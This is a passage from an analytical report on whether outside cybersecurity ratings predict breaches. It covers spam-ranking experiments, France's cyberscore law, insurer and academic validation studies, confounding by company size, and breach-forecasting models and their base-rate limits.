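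Over the next six months, the private reports had no effect. The public reports had no clear effect on most organizations, but the 25% that had sent the most spam cut it by a third. So telling a company about a problem, and even where to find it, was not enough without publicity. A private report from a large customer or a regulator might work better than one from a group of academics did.

In 2017 Whinston, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Asia, described in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*. They started with 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. Half, chosen at random, were due to get three emails, in July, September and November, and the other half got none. Each email gave the firm's spam volume, the number of phishing websites on its servers (fake sites that trick people into giving away passwords),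 its rank among its peers, and a link to a public website with the same information.

Zhuang and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log(spam + 1) = constant + α × (1 if the firm was sent the email, otherwise 0) + firm effect + month effect + error

The firm effect accounts for some firms always sending more spam than others, and the month effect accounts for changes over time that all firms share. α is the effect of the emails. Its estimated value was -0.135, or about 13% less spam, but the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to one of about 24%. Among firms that already had a spam problem, and their matched controls, α was -0.430, or about 35% less spam, which is close to the reduction by the biggest spammers in the American experiment.

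These figures come from one list of spam sources. A second list showed no effect across all firms and only a marginal one among firms with a spam problem. The third email had no significant effect, which Zhuang and colleagues take as a sign that firms stop paying attention after a few months. Only about four in ten of the firms that received the emails opened them. Because every email came with a public ranking, the experiment can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information.

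The experiments are fairly good evidence that public rankings can get organizations to clean up a visible problem, at least for some months and when the problem is large. But overlapping teams ran all of them, so an independent replication would help. They also tested a single number that no contract or insurance premium depended on. A commercial rating covers many signals and is seen by customers, so its effect could be stronger or weaker.

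### Fixing what counts toward the score

Whinston suggests that a firm might respond to a bad spam ranking by cleaning only the infected machines, or it might conclude that it probably has other problems and tighten its security overall. A firm can also block outgoing mail from its office computers, which stops the spam but leaves the malware in place.

If firms respond to ratings by improving all of their security, a better score means better security. If they fix only what the rating company can detect, their scores rise while the rest of their security stays the same, or gets worse because the fixes took money and staff from it.

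Rating companies make selective fixing easy. McKay and Valente favored rating companies whose products showed users which problems to fix to improve their score. When three of the four companies presented their results to Keskin and colleagues, they also showed how the university's score would improve if it followed their recommendations.

Suppose Larkfield Payroll, the invented company with a Bitsight-style rating of 550, closes enough open ports to move from the 30th to the 80th percentile for that signal. This adds 5 points to its weighted sum and raises its rating to 570. Restricting which employees can read the payroll database might protect its customers far more, but would not raise its rating. Larkfield would therefore be tempted to close the ports first, and an AI developer under pressure to improve its rating would face the same choice.

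The spam experiments do not show how firms respond to this temptation, because they measured only spam and phishing sites, which the rankings also reported, and not the rest of the firms' security. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the emails may have led firms to deal with other kinds of cybercrime, but leave that question for future research.

Their phishing results come closest to evidence of selective fixing. The emails reported both spam and phishing sites, but across all firms only spam fell. One explanation is that spam comes from a firm's own infected computers, whereas a phishing site on a web host's server may belong to a paying customer. Consistent with this, phishing fell among firms that were neither web hosts nor internet providers, though the reduction was only marginally significant. But few firms had any phishing sites at the start, so the experiment could easily have missed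 a real effect. Phishing also counted toward the ranking, so the result shows at most that firms fix some scored problems before others, not that they neglect unscored ones.

A better test would be to publish one measure of security and track another without publishing it, such as how fast firms install updates on their internal machines. The second measure would require evidence from inside the firms, which is harder to get.

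### France's cyberscore

A French law of March 2022 requires large online platforms and messaging services to undergo a security audit and show users the result. According to the accounting network RSM, the result is a letter grade, like the Nutri-Score on food, and auditors need accreditation from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. They examine the platform's own security, where it stores its data and how secure that storage is. SecurityScorecard mentions the law as a sign of growing demand for security metrics, but an outside scan would not satisfy it because the grade must be based on evidence from inside the platform.

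France has been slow to put the law into practice. According to Pinsent Masons' *France’s ‘Cyberscore’ law impacts online platforms*, the new rules formally took effect on October 1, 2023, but they apply only to services above a size that the government must set by decree. The Ministère de l'Économie's draft decree, *Projet de décret fixant les seuils pour l’application de la loi*, proposed a threshold of 25 million monthly visitors from France for 2024 and 15 million from 2025. Almost two years after parliament adopted the law, the deputy Olivier Faure complained in *Décret d'application de la loi « cybersécurité »* that it was still not in force and asked the government about the missing decrees.

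AFNUM (2023), a French association of digital technology manufacturers, warned during the consultation on the draft rules that results could differ between auditors. Auditors with access to a company's internal systems would see far more than a scan reveals, but they could still disagree about the grade.

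## Statistical studies comparing scores with breaches and insurance claims

Disagreement between rating companies would matter less if each company's scores still predicted breaches. Rating companies, insurance brokers and academics have checked this by comparing scores with records of breaches and insurance claims. Nearly all found more incidents among organizations with low scores. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from security, because large organizations tend to have lower scores and also attract more attacks.

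### Studies by rating companies and insurance brokers

Bitsight compared its ratings with a registry of disclosed breaches that the insurance consultancy Advisen maintains. SecurityScorecard relies on the sample that Sohval used to set its current weights. Cyber insurance brokers have better records, because clients tell them about incidents that never become public. Marsh McLennan matched its clients' incidents with Bitsight's ratings in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022). It then worked with SecurityScorecard on a similar study, *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* (2023). Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, used Bitsight's data in *Scanning the Horizon* (2024).

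| Study | Sample | Event counted | Allowance for size or industry | Difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight | 27,458 companies and 2,671 breaches over two years | Publicly disclosed breach | None stated | 400 or lower against 700 or higher: 5 times |
| Sohval, for SecurityScorecard | 16,583 organizations with a breach and 16,583 without, 2019 to mid-2023 | Publicly disclosed breach, except employee theft, stolen laptops and accidents | Matched by footprint size | F against A: 13.8 times |
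| Marsh McLennan, on Bitsight | About 12,000 insured organizations, 2018 to 2021 | Malicious attack reported to the insurer | None stated | 300–500 against 750 or higher: 4.8 times |
| SecurityScorecard and Marsh McLennan | About 12,000 insured organizations, 2019 to 2021 | Any reported incident, including accidents | Separate results by revenue and industry | No figure for the overall grade |
| Gallagher Re, on Bitsight | 62,000 organizations in 67 countries | Insurance claim | Revenue and similar data included in the prediction | Worst fifth against best fifth: 6.9 times |

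Bitsight lowers a company's rating after a known breach, so a fair test has to use ratings from before the breach. Bitsight does not say when it took the ratings for its own study. Marsh McLennan took them at the start of each year, counted the incidents that followed, and still found a gap of about the same size. Its study is therefore the better evidence, though it rests on fewer cases than the publicity suggested. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) gave the sample as 365,000 organizations, but this was the number of ratings Bitsight supplied. Only about 12,000 of those organizations were Marsh clients. They had an incident in 2.35% of almost 16,000 company-years, or about 375 incidents.

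In Marsh McLennan's data, risk rises faster at lower ratings. Compared with companies rated 750 or higher, those at 700 to 750 had 1.1 times the risk, those at 650 to 700 had 1.5 times, and those at 500 to 650 had 3.2 times. The invented payroll firm Larkfield, with its rating of 550, would be in the last group.

Marsh McLennan also found that the overall rating had only the fifth-strongest correlation with incidents, behind speed of installing updates, outdated desktop software, unwanted programs and outdated mobile software. Encryption settings and certificates came ninth and eleventh among the 13 components with a significant correlation, yet they make up a quarter of Bitsight's current rating. Sohval, by contrast, found that outdated encryption had the strongest correlation with disclosed breaches. The two studies counted different events in different organizations, so both results may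 be right. If they are, no single set of weights is best for every buyer.

SecurityScorecard's ratio of 13.8 is hard to compare with the others. Half of the organizations in Sohval's sample had suffered a breach, whereas only a few percent do in a typical year. Overrepresenting victims tends to understate the ratio between two grades, while testing the weights on the same breaches used to set them tends to overstate it. The true ratio could therefore be higher or lower than 13.8. In the June 2025 edition of Sohval's methodology, SecurityScorecard still quoted 13.8 as the result of its validation.

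According to Carrier Management (2024), Gallagher Re's ratio reached 6.93 only after the company added company characteristics to the scan data, and revenue was still the strongest predictor of claims. An earlier study by Gallagher (2022) also found that revenue was the strongest predictor and that only a small percentage of the scan data improved the prediction. Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024), however, presents the ratio as the effect of weak security controls.

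The 2024 study does test its model on companies left out of the training data. If an insurer had dropped the 20% of clients that the model rated riskiest, its loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums) would have been 16% lower. This is good evidence that the combined data are worth money to an insurer, but it does not show how much of that value comes from the scans and how much from knowing a company's revenue.

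All of these studies come from companies with a commercial interest. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard were testing their own products, and SecurityScorecard supplied five of the nine people on its joint project with Marsh McLennan. Brokers have less reason to favor a particular rating company. Marsh McLennan did not let Bitsight see its incident data, and it published the finding that four components predict incidents better than Bitsight's overall rating.

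### Large and attractive targets

Confounding occurs when something else affects both the score and the risk of a breach. Woods and Böhme's 2021 paper *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") describes the problem with a causal model in which what happens to an organization depends on its security, the threat it faces, and its exposure, or roughly how much there is to attack. Researchers can't observe any of these directly, so they have to use indicators. If they leave out threat and exposure, they can get perverse results, such as that organizations that spend more on security are compromised more often. A bank, for example, may spend a lot on security because criminals keep attacking it.

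In the joint study by SecurityScorecard and Marsh McLennan, 1.6% of companies with revenue below $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those with more than $1 billion. Such a difference can make a score seem to predict incidents when it only reflects company size. Suppose that a rating company gives low scores to 70% of large companies and 30% of small ones, and that its scores are otherwise unrelated to the risk of an incident. Out of 1,000 large and 1,000 small companies, 700 large and 300 small ones would have low scores. At the study's rates, about 74 of these 1,000 would have an incident, which is 1.8 times the roughly 41 incidents among the 1,000 companies with high scores.

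For company size alone to produce Marsh McLennan's ratio of 4.8, the rating company would have to give low scores to about 95% of large companies and only 5% of small ones. Real ratings are much less closely tied to size. In developed Europe, for instance, IHS Markit found an average Bitsight rating of 605 for the largest listed companies and 667 for the smallest. Size probably explains part of the gap in risk between low-rated and high-rated companies, but not all.

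A company's attractiveness to attackers is harder to allow for, because nobody has data on how many attackers want to get into each company. It can also hide the benefit of good security. Financial firms generally had the highest Bitsight ratings in IHS Markit's data. Yet Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), point out that such firms often become victims despite investing in the best controls, because attackers single them out. Similarly, a frontier AI developer probably faces more determined attackers than the average company with the same score.

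Web hosting is an extreme example of the effect of size. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues studied phishing and malware on websites run by 1,259 hosting providers, using 15 security indicators gathered from 442,684 domains. According to Woods and Seymour's summary, the numbers of internet addresses and domains a provider managed explained 71% of the variance in abuse, and adding the security indicators explained only another 3%. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues report that the indicators explained between 10% and 19% of the variance that remained after controlling for size. The two figures are compatible, because 3 points is about a tenth of the 29% that size leaves unexplained.

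A companion study, *Rotten apples or bad harvest?*, covered 45,358 hosting providers and explained 84% of the variation in abuse with structural factors alone. This is partly because a provider with twice as many customer websites will have about twice as many hacked ones, even if it is just as careful. Studies that only record whether a company had a breach are less affected by size, but a company with more machines still has more places where a breach can happen.

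Woods and Böhme conclude that indicators of security do help to explain who gets compromised once a study accounts for threat and exposure, especially if it uses several of them. Böhme (2021), in *Quantifying Cyber Risk*, adds that indicators of exposure explain more of the variance than indicators of security. A good test of ratings therefore has to compare organizations that are alike in other ways, or follow the same organization over time.

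### Hospitals compared with themselves

*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) started with about 4,800 American hospitals. It identified 257 that had a breach between 2014 and 2019, using the US health department's public list of breaches that affected more than 500 people. It matched these with 331 hospitals that had no breach but were similar in ownership, teaching status, number of beds, revenue and expenses. The sample covered 588 hospitals over six years, or 3,528 hospital-years.

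Bitsight supplied the monthly ratings. Choi and Johnson shifted each rating by a month. For the month of a breach and the 12 months after it, they substituted the rating from the month before, so that the breach itself could not drag the score down. They then averaged the ratings by year and fitted an equation of the form

log(odds of a breach) = hospital effect + year effect + β × rating

where the odds are the probability of a breach divided by the probability of no breach. The hospital effect absorbs everything about a hospital that stays the same, such as its size or its appeal to criminals. The year effect absorbs changes that affect all hospitals at once. What remains is the question of whether a hospital is more likely to have a breach in the years when its own rating is low.

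Each additional point on a hospital's Bitsight rating was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach (p = 0.015). These reductions compound, so a rating 100 points higher corresponds to about 45% lower odds (0.994^100 ≈ 0.55). Each additional point on Bitsight's separate score for compromised machines was associated with 0.4% lower odds (p = 0.043), or about 33% lower odds per 100 points. A 100-point rise would be unusual for one hospital, though, since the average hospital rating rose by only 45 points over the whole period, from 592 to 637.

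Choi and Johnson also converted their results into yearly probabilities of a breach, which are much less useful. The estimates are 49.4% for a rating of 300, 43.9% for 350 and 38.3% for 400. The 95% confidence interval at 400 runs from 2.5% to 74.1%, and the intervals for ratings of 450 and above include zero. Most hospitals had ratings between 600 and 780, so the model's estimate for a typical hospital is statistically compatible with no risk. The paper's abstract gives a range of 14% to 33% for hospitals with low ratings, but the main text gives 38.3% to 49.4%. The abstract's upper figure matches the text's figure for a rating of 450, so the abstract may refer to a higher set of ratings.

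Neither range describes the risk to an ordinary hospital, because Choi and Johnson selected their sample so that 44% of the hospitals had suffered a breach. Those 257 hospitals are only about 5% of all 4,800 over six years, or less than 1% a year. The statistical method makes the sample even less typical. It estimates a separate effect for each hospital, so it can use only hospitals that had both years with a breach and years without one. This excludes the 331 hospitals without a breach. The remaining 257 each had a breach in at least one year out of six, so their average rate is at least about 17% a year. The relative result still holds, because overrepresenting breached hospitals raises the odds by the same factor at every rating.

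Comparing each hospital with itself over time removes much of the confounding, but not the confounding from changes that affect the rating and the risk at the same time. For example, taking over a badly run clinic might lower a hospital's rating and raise its risk, without the rating itself affecting the risk. Many hospital breaches also result from lost or stolen devices and other human error, which a scan can reflect only indirectly.

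Bitsight did not fund the study, and Choi had no connection with the company, but Johnson was an early adviser to it and held unexpired options from that time. Even so, the study is stronger evidence than the rating companies' own ratios, because it shows that ratings give some information about breaches that a hospital's size does not.

### What ratings add to size and industry

Another approach is to predict breaches from company size and industry alone, then measure how much adding ratings improves the prediction. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) did this for 38,345 companies in health care, oil and gas, and retail. Of these companies, 3.29% had a recorded data breach between May 2017 and May 2020.

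The researchers trained three models on 70% of the companies and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen victim than to a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing would score 50%.

| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Number of employees and industry | 76.5% |
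| The same, plus Bitsight's ratings of the company | 77.8% |
| The same, plus data on its suppliers | 78.8% |

The ratings added 1.3 percentage points, which is statistically significant but small. This figure understates how much information the ratings contain, because some of what they measure overlaps with size and industry, which the first model already included. But a buyer who already knows a supplier's size and industry learns only a little more from its rating.

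The data on suppliers added another point. Hu and colleagues mapped more than 600,000 links between the companies and their suppliers of software, hosting, payment processing and other digital services. They counted each company's suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers, weighted the services by risk, and included the suppliers' ratings and past breaches. A company with many suppliers may be at greater risk because attackers can reach it through any of them. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these counts could also measure how complex a company's own systems are.

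The counts may even be making up for poor data on company size. Hu and colleagues list the ten companies whose predicted risk rose most when they added ratings and supplier data to the basic model. Eight are recorded as having exactly 100 employees, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown number. If some of them are actually large, their long lists of suppliers may simply have indicated their true size to the model.

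Bitsight also supplied data and feedback for this study, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid part of the cost. Hardly any research on ratings is possible without a rating company's cooperation, so even academic results depend on that company's maps and records.

### A review of eighteen studies

Woods and Seymour collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, that compared security measures with real incidents at organizations. Because the studies used different methods, Woods and Seymour looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top instead of averaging the results.

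Managing the attack surface (everything an attacker can reach from outside) came first, and installing updates quickly came second. In a 2023 survey of Marsh's clients, for example, organizations that hardened their systems by tightening settings and removing unneeded functions were 5.58 times less likely to file a claim. The next-best measure had a ratio of 2.92. The insurer Coalition found that clients running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim, and that clients with a single unrepaired critical flaw were 33% more likely to file one.

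Woods and Seymour count an organization's size as part of its attack surface, the part it can't reduce without doing less business. Attack surface therefore ranks first partly because of the same effect of size seen in the hosting studies, so the ranking conflicts less than it first appears to with their finding that security indicators added little. The result for updates is more informative, because two companies of the same size can differ greatly in how fast they install them. Gallagher Re's claims data and both Marsh McLennan studies support this result, but they are not fully independent, since Marsh McLennan's clients and Bitsight's scans each appear in more than one of them. Also, when Sohval refitted SecurityScorecard's weights in 2022, the weight for updates went down.

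Woods and Seymour note that industry studies don't go through academic peer review and that few studies of any kind were designed to test cause and effect. They find it reassuring that the top two measures are routine chores, not products someone could sell. This eases concern about bias from companies that sell firewalls and antivirus software, but less so about bias from rating companies, which sell measurements of both chores.

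They also warn of a searchlight effect, in which researchers study what they can easily measure. Scans reveal open ports and old software, so many studies cover those. Internal monitoring and control over administrator accounts appear only in questionnaire studies, where they did well. A security measure may be missing from the top of the ranking only because few people have tested it.

The measured benefit of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, varies greatly with the setting. A Microsoft study found that it cut the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, but among the 11 measures in the Marsh survey, it was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that organizations apply it unevenly, or that Marsh's large clients face more skilled attackers. The second explanation fits a study of Google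 accounts, in which confirming a login on a device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks.

Newer insurance research has continued to use evidence from inside companies. Marsh McLennan (2025) compared claims with clients' own assessments of 12 security measures (Recamara, *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*) and found that organizations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to experience a serious incident. Rehearsing may help a company stop an intruder before the damage leads to a claim, though it does not keep intruders out. It may also be a sign of a well-run company, as an up-to-date certificate is in an outside scan, so evidence from inside a company is open to confounding too.

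### Breaches that nobody reports

All these studies count only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. In Choi and Johnson's data, fewer than 1% of American hospitals a year appeared on the government's list of breaches. Yet in a 2019 survey they cite, more than 80% of the hospitals reported a significant security incident in the previous 12 months. The survey used a much broader definition, but the contrast still shows how little of what happens gets into the public record.

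Underreporting does not necessarily distort a relative risk. If 5% of low-rated companies and 1% of high-rated ones suffer a breach, and half of each group's breaches become public, the recorded rates are 2.5% and 0.5%, and the ratio is still 5. Underreporting does distort the ratio when it depends on the score or on something related to it. A company with poor security may also be poor at noticing intruders, so its breaches are more likely to be missing from the data, which makes the recorded ratio smaller than the true one. Large companies tend to have lower scores and get more attention from journalists and regulators, so their breaches are more likely to be recorded, which has the opposite effect.

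Disclosure laws also affect which breaches get recorded. American hospitals must disclose large losses of patient data, so they feature heavily in breach databases. Hu and colleagues found that being a hospital or health care company was one of the strongest predictors of a breach, and they suggest the reporting duty as a possible reason. In IHS Markit's data, ratings tracked breaches more consistently in North America than elsewhere, perhaps because companies in other regions disclose less. In developed Europe, for instance, the companies furthest below their industry's median rating had a breach in 0.27% of months, compared with 0.34% for the group just above them.

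Insurance records don't depend on incidents becoming public, but they have other limitations. They include only organizations that bought insurance and only incidents that those organizations reported. Insurers may also have turned away applicants with bad scores. According to Marsh McLennan's paper, Bitsight's customers include insurers that write more than half of the world's cyber insurance by premium. A company that got a policy despite a low rating may have convinced its insurer that its security was better than the rating suggested. Claims data would then understate the risk associated with low ratings among companies in general.

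Espionage is especially likely to be missing from records of breaches and insurance claims. Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want to be paid, but a spy who copies trade secrets and leaves no trace prompts no breach notice or insurance claim. Rules that protect patients' data would not require a hospital to disclose the theft of its own research, and a better record of reported breaches would not help find such cases.

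### What a ratio of risks tells a buyer

A relative risk can help a bank decide which of its thousand suppliers to examine first, but it does not give the probability that a particular supplier will have a breach. According to Bitsight, the insurance data company Verisk found a breach probability below 1% for organizations rated 700 or higher and nearly 3% for those rated below 500. By these figures, a bank that replaced a supplier rated 480 with a similar one rated 720 would lower its risk by about two percentage points. About 97% of the low-rated suppliers would have had no recorded breach, which limits how well any score can identify individual victims.

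The large ratios also come from comparing the best-rated companies with the worst-rated. A bank choosing between suppliers rated 710 and 760 would learn almost nothing from the ratings, since Marsh McLennan found only 1.1 times the risk in the lower group. A good rating doesn't rule out a breach either. Of the 934 breaches at North American companies in IHS Markit's data, 379 (41%) happened at companies rated above their industry's median.

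A ratio also does not show what would happen if a supplier improved its score. Closing its open ports would reduce Larkfield's risk only if attackers could get in through them, or if closing them were part of a wider effort to improve security. Choi and Johnson come closest to answering this because they followed the same hospitals as their ratings changed, but they could not tell which changes in security caused the ratings to change.

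Finally, each ratio applies only to the mix of incidents used to calculate it. Marsh McLennan's incidents were malicious attacks such as ransomware, business interruption and data breaches. If low-rated companies had five times as many ransomware attacks but no more espionage than other companies, the overall ratio would still be close to five, because ransomware and similar crimes would make up nearly all of the recorded cases. That ratio could be accurate for insurers without helping to predict which companies a foreign intelligence service will manage to steal from.

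## Forecasting experiments that try to pick out future victims

Forecasting experiments try to identify which organizations will be breached next. A study can show that low-rated organizations have more breaches without being able to do this. Researchers fit a model to earlier incidents and test it on later ones. They measure the share of later victims that the model flags (the true positive rate) and the share of non-victims that it flags (the false positive rate). The split by date matters because a model fitted to all the incidents at once can use patterns that nobody could have known in advance.

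### The Michigan experiment

Later researchers usually compare their results with those of an experiment led from the University of Michigan, which Liu, Sarabi and colleagues described in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). They represented each organization by 258 numbers, all obtained without its cooperation. Five covered configuration faults: untrusted website certificates, mail servers that forward anyone's email, two kinds of badly configured DNS server, and network routes that appear only briefly. Another was the organization's number of internet addresses.

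The other 252 came from eleven public blacklists of addresses that send spam, host phishing sites or scan other machines. For each activity, the researchers counted the organization's blacklisted addresses on each of 60 days, which gave 180 numbers. The last 72 summarized how the counts changed. The researchers classed days as good, normal or bad, depending on whether the count was well below, near or well above the organization's own average. They then measured, among other things, how often the organization entered a run of bad days and how long the run lasted.

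They took more than 1,000 incidents from three public collections. The largest was the VERIS Community Database, maintained by a team at the telecommunications company Verizon. They chose non-victims at random from about 2.9 million holders of internet addresses.

Their model was a random forest, a collection of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether more than a certain fraction of the organization's certificates are untrusted, and then predicts whether the organization will become a victim. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random part of the data. The model combines their predictions into a score between 0 and 1 and flags every organization that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more victims but also flags more non-victims.

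For the VERIS incidents, Liu and colleagues trained the random forest on incidents from August to December 2013 and tested it on incidents from 2014. The blacklist data for each test case came from the two months before the incident's month. With all three collections combined, the random forest reached a true positive rate of 90% at a false positive rate of 10%. It did about as well at predicting incidents up to a year ahead.

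The 72 summary numbers predicted incidents better on their own than any other group. An organization's cleanup speed was more informative than its number of blacklisted machines. The five configuration faults were the worst predictors on their own but considerably improved the forecast when combined with the rest. This fits the rating companies' argument that visible neglect suggests neglect elsewhere, though it is weak evidence without other support.

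### What a flag is worth

A true positive rate of 90% does not mean that 90% of the flagged organizations will have a breach. That share depends on the base rate, the proportion of all organizations that suffer one in the period:

share of flags that are right = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and b is the base rate. The table applies a model with the Michigan error rates to 10,000 organizations.

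| | 100 future victims | 10 future victims |
|---|---|---|
| Victims flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Non-victims flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Risk of an organization without a flag | 0.11% | 0.01% |

Both columns are realistic. Hu and colleagues found that 1.00% to 1.55% of their companies had a recorded breach in each year of their study, so the first column resembles a one-year forecast. The second column is close to a one-month forecast, because a month has roughly a twelfth of the breaches. The main Michigan result uses a one-month window.

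The model is still informative, because in the first column a flagged organization is about 74 times as likely to have a breach as an unflagged one. A bank with 1,000 suppliers could question the roughly 108 that are flagged and expect to reach nine of the ten that will have a breach. But it should not cancel their contracts, because about 99 of the 108 would not have a breach.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these forecasts. Liu and colleagues report 90% accuracy for their model, but point out that a model that flags nobody would be right more than 99% of the time.

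### Which incidents the model learned from

The VERIS incidents in the experiment included 368 attacks on web applications, 59 cases of criminal malware and only 16 of cyber espionage. Another 213 lacked enough detail to classify. The two smaller collections added 113 website defacements and 104 denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker floods a site with traffic and doesn't need to break in.

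Untrusted website certificates, a sign of a badly run website, were the most important of the configuration faults in the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the incidents were attacks on websites.

Espionage made up 2.4% of the VERIS incidents. A model that missed every espionage case but caught all the others would have had a true positive rate of nearly 98%, so the reported 90% is almost no evidence that the model can predict espionage. Liu and colleagues also excluded physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, so their model, like SecurityScorecard's weights, was not fitted to cases of employee theft.

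Some of the labels are also attached to the wrong organization. A hacker defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, which was on servers rented from the hosting company Linode. The researchers could not separate the city's part of the network from the rest, so they recorded Linode as the victim and used measurements of its whole network. They accepted such cases because leaving them out would have made the sample too small.

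### The largest breaches of 2014

At an example threshold of 0.85, Liu and colleagues' model caught 91% of the VERIS victims and wrongly flagged 10% of non-victims. The experiment's results also cover five companies whose breaches a trade publication had listed as the largest of 2014.

| Company | Score | Flagged at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 0.92 (its hosting provider, Online Tech) | Yes |
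| Sony Pictures | 0.90 | Yes |
| eBay | 0.88 | Yes |
| Home Depot | 0.85 | Yes |
| Target | 0.84 | No |

The fair comparison for these five companies is with other very large companies that had no breach, but Liu and colleagues do not give those companies' scores. If the model flagged 60% of such companies, it would flag at least four out of five by chance about a third of the time. At a rate of 10%, that would happen less than once in 2,000 tries, but 10% is the rate for randomly chosen holders of internet addresses, most of them far smaller than these five companies. JPMorgan's result also depends on accepting another company's score in place of its own.

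The US government attributed the attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. Sony's score of 0.90 is consistent with the idea that poor visible upkeep also makes a company easier for a state to breach. Liu and colleagues do not claim this, and write that their method is not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives, such as the one on Sony. They consider the score closer to the likelihood that an organization falls victim if somebody targets it. On that reading, Sony's high score makes sense, but a single case cannot show how many companies with low scores states have also breached.

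### Choosing the non-victims

A forecasting model can look better than it is if the non-victims are too easy to recognize. *Security Posture-Based Incident Forecasting* (Weber, Goodman and Mulugeta, 2022) tested this with three groups of non-victims, one drawn from a list of innovative cybersecurity companies, one from the names on website certificates, and one from random internet addresses. The study left out blacklists and relied on the configuration of 714,244 internet-facing machines belonging to 785 organizations, about 200 of which were victims.

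On average, the model classified 73% of organizations correctly, with a false positive rate of 25%. It had more trouble distinguishing victims' machines from cybersecurity companies' machines than from those of the other two groups. Weber and colleagues explain that size helped the model in the two easier comparisons. A signal's association with victims could also change between comparisons. For example, one response from a common type of web server was associated with victims in two comparisons but not in the third.

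Organizations counted as non-victims can also include victims that never reported a breach. Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for this in *STRisk*, a study of 3,811 American organizations. They combined technical signals with Twitter posts about each organization. They used six models to look for hidden victims among the 3,016 supposed non-victims, and relabeled 347 of them as victims. A model trained on 70% of the corrected data reached an AUC of 98.4% on the rest, where random guessing would score 50%.

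That figure is hard to trust because the test data included labels that similar models had changed, so it partly measures how well the models agree with each other. Hammouchi and colleagues also tested their system on breaches from March 2020 to March 2021, after the period covered by the training data. It caught 43% of them when given three months of data from before each breach, and 71% when given six months. They do not say how many breaches they tested. Three sevenths and five sevenths round to these percentages, so the number could be as small as seven. This test included no non-victims either, so the false positive rate is unknown.

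### Ransomware victims and other victims

Many small organizations rent all their servers and have no internet addresses of their own, so the Michigan method cannot score them. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025), by three researchers who had worked on the Michigan experiment, used websites instead. Their software visited up to a few dozen pages of each site and recorded the technologies it recognized, such as the publishing system, advertising tools and bot protection. It found 55 technologies on the website of the genetic testing company 23andMe.

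The researchers turned these into 1,013 features. They used 817 organizations from the VERIS database and 931 from a list of ransomware attacks as victims, all from 2022 and 2023. They used 3,971 popular websites as non-victims, each with a privacy policy, a sign that a real organization ran the site. They trained separate models for the two kinds of victim and also tested how much they could predict from an organization's industry.

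| Information in the model | AUC, VERIS victims | AUC, ransomware victims |
|---|---|---|
| Website technologies | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| Industry | 90.7% | 80.6% |
| Both | 94.9% | 89.5% |

The AUC of 92.3% for VERIS victims is only slightly higher than the 90.7% achieved using industry alone. Schools and universities are heavily overrepresented among these victims, so a model can score well mainly by picking them out. Ransomware victims are spread more evenly across industries, and the technologies add more to the forecast for them.

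The models also did clearly worse on the kind of victim they weren't trained on. The model trained on VERIS victims had an AUC of 79.3% on ransomware victims, and the one trained on ransomware victims had an AUC of 84.9% on VERIS victims. Sarabi and colleagues conclude that a model needs training on the type of incident it is supposed to predict. Accuracy dropped even though both collections consist of publicly reported attacks, many of them by criminals. The drop could well be larger for espionage, which has too few recorded cases to train a separate model.

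Sarabi and colleagues avoid calling their results forecasts because they visited the websites after the incidents, when a victim might already have rebuilt its site. When they repeated the experiment with archived pages from before each incident, the AUC fell. They attribute the drop to gaps in the archive. In support of this, the AUC fell nearly as much for a model that used current pages but only the features available in the archive.

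They also acknowledge Woods and Böhme's objection that drawing victims and non-victims from different sources may teach a model to recognize large corporations. Requiring a privacy policy removes some websites that don't belong to organizations, but it doesn't match the rest to the victims by size.

The model's scores look well calibrated within the sample, where about 31% of organizations were victims. Among organizations with a score of 50%, about half were victims. But if only 1% of organizations in the real world have a recorded breach, and the sample is otherwise representative, a score of 50% corresponds to a risk of about 2%.

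### Whether a forecast outlasts the attacks it learned from

Attackers change their methods, so a model that did well in testing can become outdated. Liu and colleagues argue that an organization's habits change more slowly than the threats it faces, which would help a model based on those habits stay useful for longer. Sarabi and colleagues tested the website model over a short period, using 391 ransomware victims from January to July 2024. The version trained on earlier ransomware attacks performed about as well as before.

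For longer periods, the best evidence comes from *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Harel and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the Michigan model with new data and tested it on incidents from 2024 and 2025. The rebuilt model had an AUC of 74.4%, or 77.5% with a neural network in place of the random forest. Liu and colleagues gave no AUC, but a model that catches 90% of victims at a 10% false positive rate would normally have an AUC of about 90% or more.

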